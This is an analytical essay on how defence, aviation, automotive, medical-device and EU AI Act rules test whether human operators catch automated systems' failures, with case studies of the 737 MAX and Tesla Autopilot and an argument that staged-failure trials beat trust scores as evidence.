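Little is publicly known about how the review works in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of asking the department how it was carrying out the revised process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have ever turned down a weapon because of how its operators performed, or what they have accepted as a demonstration.

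An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A redesigned display and a shorter training course are not on this list, although either could change how often operators catch errors. The directive does require monitoring for changes in how people use the weapon, so the services might notice such an effect after fielding.

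These rules may change. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), orders faster adoption of AI and an update of the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a more basic problem: people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which weapons need the senior review, so revising it could remove evidence about operators from some approvals even if the criteria stayed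 the same. The criteria described here date from January 2023, and anyone applying them should check for a later version.

### How defence testers assess operators

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives testers more detailed instructions. It covers tests of whether a system works in realistic military use, and it applies to unarmed systems too. Testers must evaluate how well the human and the machine work together, including which tasks each performs, what might stop them from succeeding, and how usable the system is. The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, though their stated purpose is to inform the system's development.

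Several of the manual's measures for human-machine integration assess the machine rather than its operator. It defines response time as how quickly the system reacts to its user, and workload as how much work the system can handle. A drone could do well on both while its operator was overwhelmed. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until methods for testing them mature, so it would not cover an AI agent built on a language model, although people easily trust such agents' plausible but faulty plans.

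The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 comes closest to addressing the use of trust as evidence. It describes trust as "a personal, human feature" that varies with factors such as experience, education and personality, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. It leaves military leaders to manage differences in trust through training. Testers are to establish when the system works, when it doesn't and when this is unknown, and whether its interfaces give people enough information to do their jobs.

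This division of labour keeps testers from mistaking a popular system for a good one. However, it leaves operators' trust to commanders and trainers, who may never see the test data. If testers find that a detector fails in fog, someone still has to check that operators rely on it less in fog. The guidebook warns that a gap between what people expect of a system and what it can do may lead to failures. An earlier companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing will be critical.

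The guidebook recommends different tests for different kinds of supervision. If a human must approve each action, testers should check whether the interface lets her make an informed decision. If she only monitors the system and steps in when necessary, they should test whether the system detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she can respond. They should also test what happens when the system relies on a human to intervene and nobody does.

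Testing only how operators respond to alerts can make a supervised system look much safer than it is. Suppose a drone raises an alert for 90 percent of its dangerous failures. Its operator responds correctly to 95 percent of the alerts but notices only 20 percent of the failures that occur without one. She then catches 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5 percent of all failures, but her measured rate would be 95 percent in a trial where every failure came with an alert. In 1,000 failures, she would miss 125, while the trial result would imply only 50.

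According to the guidebook, models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform when several complex systems interact, and methods that assume predictable human responses may fail under stress. These limits are a good reason not to require a single standard measure of teamwork, but testers can still stage failures and count how many the operators miss. The guidebook is only advisory, so a program could ignore it without breaking a rule.

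### Airliners and the assumptions behind the 737 MAX

In civil aviation, section 25.1302 of the US standards for large aeroplanes deals directly with how crews use equipment. It has been in force since 2013, and Europe has a nearly identical rule. The manufacturer must show that qualified, trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment's intended function. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the errors reasonably expected in service.

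A manufacturer must show this to get its design approved, but it can do so in several ways. In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts comparison with an earlier design, written descriptions and engineering analysis, as well as evaluations and tests with pilots. This flexibility is sensible for a familiar radio panel, because a new trial would reveal little. For a new system that acts by itself, a comparison with older equipment could carry over an assumption about pilots that no longer holds.

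The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on such an assumption. The aircraft's MCAS flight control function automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

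According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, use the trim switches to relieve the force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for cutting power to the trim motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing relied on them to class an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two grades below "catastrophic".

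The classification determined how much other evidence Boeing needed. The usual standards allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one less than about once in a billion. An assumption about pilots therefore raised the machine's permitted failure rate by a factor of up to 10,000.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail surface, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In the accidents, the sensor fault also made the control column shake violently and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The simulator test therefore measured how pilots behave in a much easier situation than a real sensor failure. The delivery drone's testers would make a similar mistake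 if they staged failures in good light when most real ones happen in low sun.

A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. Boeing's analysis relied on pilots responding within four seconds. One slow response does not establish how often other pilots would be slow, but it was a specific reason to doubt the safety claim and should have led to more trials.

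The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut off the trim motor and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. An authority that heard only about this flight might have concluded that Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond was sound.

Operators' trust would have been almost useless as evidence here. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual that airlines gave their pilots, so most pilots had no opinion of it and could have sincerely reported high trust in the aircraft. A trial with ordinary airline pilots and a realistic sensor fault would have been far more informative.

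Before the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service in November 2020, the FAA required changes to the aircraft and to pilot training. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Pilots must complete simulator training that covers MCAS. Authorities from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union evaluated the proposed training with airline crews of varying experience. The redesign probably matters more than the training because it makes safety depend less on pilots responding quickly and correctly.

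The NTSB also asked the FAA to change its method of approval by making manufacturers consider all the alerts that a failure could produce, and by developing better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA can use this information to question assumptions about how pilots respond, but finding out whether they are right requires a trial.

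Regulators are still developing rules for AI on aircraft. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) and invited comments until February 2026. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and combines machine learning assurance with human factors and an ethics assessment. EASA planned a further proposal to apply these general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Regulators can already refuse approval under section 25.1302 and its European counterpart, but not under the proposal alone.

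The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a rule. It advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can blur who is responsible for what. It also distinguishes AI that stops learning before approval from AI that continues to learn in service. Neither point gives operators' trust a role as evidence. The warning against personification suggests that the FAA would look unfavourably on an argument that crews trust an AI system as they would trust a colleague.

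### Driver assistance in cars

Car regulators face a harder version of the problem because they cannot choose or train the operators. A buyer may first use driver assistance on the drive home from the dealer. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Countries that apply it use type approval, which means an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it.

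The regulation deals with overreliance mainly by requiring the system to monitor the driver. The system must detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and warn them with increasing urgency. If they still do not respond, it must try to bring the car safely to a stop. It must also temporarily prevent drivers who persistently fail to stay engaged from using it. Manufacturers must not mislead customers about what the system can do, and after approval they must monitor how it performs and report to the authority.

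Driver monitoring makes each driver's behaviour a condition of using the system on every trip. A driver who has grown complacent after a year gets the same warnings as a new one, which no test before approval could achieve. But the car monitors only what its sensors can detect, and a driver can look straight ahead with both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. The authority's inspectors check on a track and on public roads that the warnings work as described, but these checks do not measure how many drivers who look attentive would notice the system's errors in time.

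The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA therefore cannot use evidence about drivers to block a system before sale, but it can use that evidence to force changes afterwards.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, relied heavily on operator evidence. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use, and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. In 59 of these, it had been visible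 for at least five seconds, in which time a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 150 metres.

When the agency closed this investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for the freedom Autopilot gave them. Crash records alone can't show how often drivers fail to intervene, because the records leave out cases where the driver took over in time. They do show that many drivers missed hazards they could have seen, which is enough to contradict a claim that supervision makes the system safe.

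In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate. It cited crashes in cars that had received the update and preliminary results of its own tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Crashes after the update do not prove that it failed, since even a good remedy might prevent only half of them. Because the defect was largely in how people behaved with the software, counting the added alerts would not be enough to judge the remedy. The agency would need to compare how attentive drivers were before and after the update, over similar distances and on similar roads.

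### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the clearest example of an authority that asks for evidence of users' mistakes. Its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends a validation test for devices whose misuse could cause serious harm. The participants must represent the device's intended users, with at least 15 from each distinct group, such as nurses and patients. After training similar to what real users will get, they use the final design under realistic conditions and perform every task in which an error could seriously hurt someone.

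Suppose 15 nurses set up a new infusion pump and one of them enters ten times the correct dose. The manufacturer has to find out why the error happened, usually by interviewing the nurse, and consider whether a better design could prevent it. Reporting a 93 percent success rate is not enough. If the decimal point is hard to see, the manufacturer should change the display and test it again. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the FDA can request more evidence and decline to clear or approve a device if the risk of such errors is unacceptable.

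With 15 participants, a test of this kind finds common problems and misses most rare ones.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that at least one of 15 makes it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

Even if nobody makes an error, the test rules out only error rates above about 18 percent at 95 percent confidence. It works well for finding interface flaws, but it could not support the delivery drone's claim that operators miss at most 1 percent of dangerous failures.

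For software that points out possible disease in medical images, the FDA also recommends studies in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. These studies directly measure how well clinicians perform with the software, so the FDA can see whether they reject or follow false marks rather than infer it from the software's accuracy. However, the studies take place under controlled conditions. Early mammography software helped radiologists in such studies but later failed to improve detection in ordinary clinics.

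### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

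Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard if it does not change what people do. In an experiment described earlier, telling people to take their time and check the display carefully did not make their decisions more accurate. A provider might display a warning about overreliance when the system starts and argue that it had made users aware. A trial in which testers give overseers wrong output and count how often the overseers accept it would be much better evidence. Article 14 does not require such a trial, but a provider could run one.

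A provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers Article 14, before putting a high-risk system on the market. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most systems outside regulated products, but for many medical devices an independent body does it and can refuse a certificate. Article 14 would not directly govern most of the machines discussed above, because the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and aircraft and cars mostly remain under their own legislation.

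The dates have also changed. The Act as adopted applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers therefore need to check the amended law, rather than the 2024 text, for the date that applies to their type of system.

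### Which rules test what operators do

The rules differ most in whether an authority can expect to see people using the system.

| Field | Evidence about operators | Does the rule call for observing behaviour? | Can it prevent use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomous weapons | Demonstration of human judgment, certified training | Yes, but it sets no method or pass mark | Yes, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver |
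| Airliners | Proof that trained crews can do their tasks safely | Often, though analysis or comparison may suffice | Yes |
| Cars under UN rules | Working checks on drivers' attention, accurate information, reports from service | Yes, by the car on every trip | Yes |
| Cars in the United States | Crash data and investigations after sale | Only after people are using the system | Not before sale, but it can force a recall |
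| US medical devices | Test with representative users, studies of clinicians with and without the software | Yes, for tasks where errors could cause serious harm | Yes |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Design for oversight, instructions, competent staff | It prescribes no test of overseers | Yes, though many providers assess themselves |

None of these rules makes a trust score grounds for approval. A manufacturer could include a trust questionnaire in its supporting documents, and a reviewer might find the comments useful. But a high score would not make up for a pump that led nurses to enter the wrong dose or a cockpit where pilots could not find the right switch.

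The Department of Defense guidebook gives a general reason for avoiding such scores. Citing Goodhart's law, it says that developers tend to aim at fixed numbers or find ways round them, and recommends that policy specify outcomes, decisions and processes instead. It considers Directive 3000.09 a success of this approach because the 2012 version needed only minor changes in 2023, despite a decade of progress in AI. However, a rule that requires only a demonstration of "appropriate" judgment can survive any change in technology partly because almost any demonstration might satisfy it.

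The FDA's method partly avoids both problems. It sets no score for manufacturers to aim for, but it specifies who must take part, which tasks they must perform and what must happen after a serious error. A weapons authority could similarly require representative operators to face staged failures, including some without an alert, and require an explanation for each failure they miss. If approval depended on a low miss rate, the authority would need many more than 15 operators.
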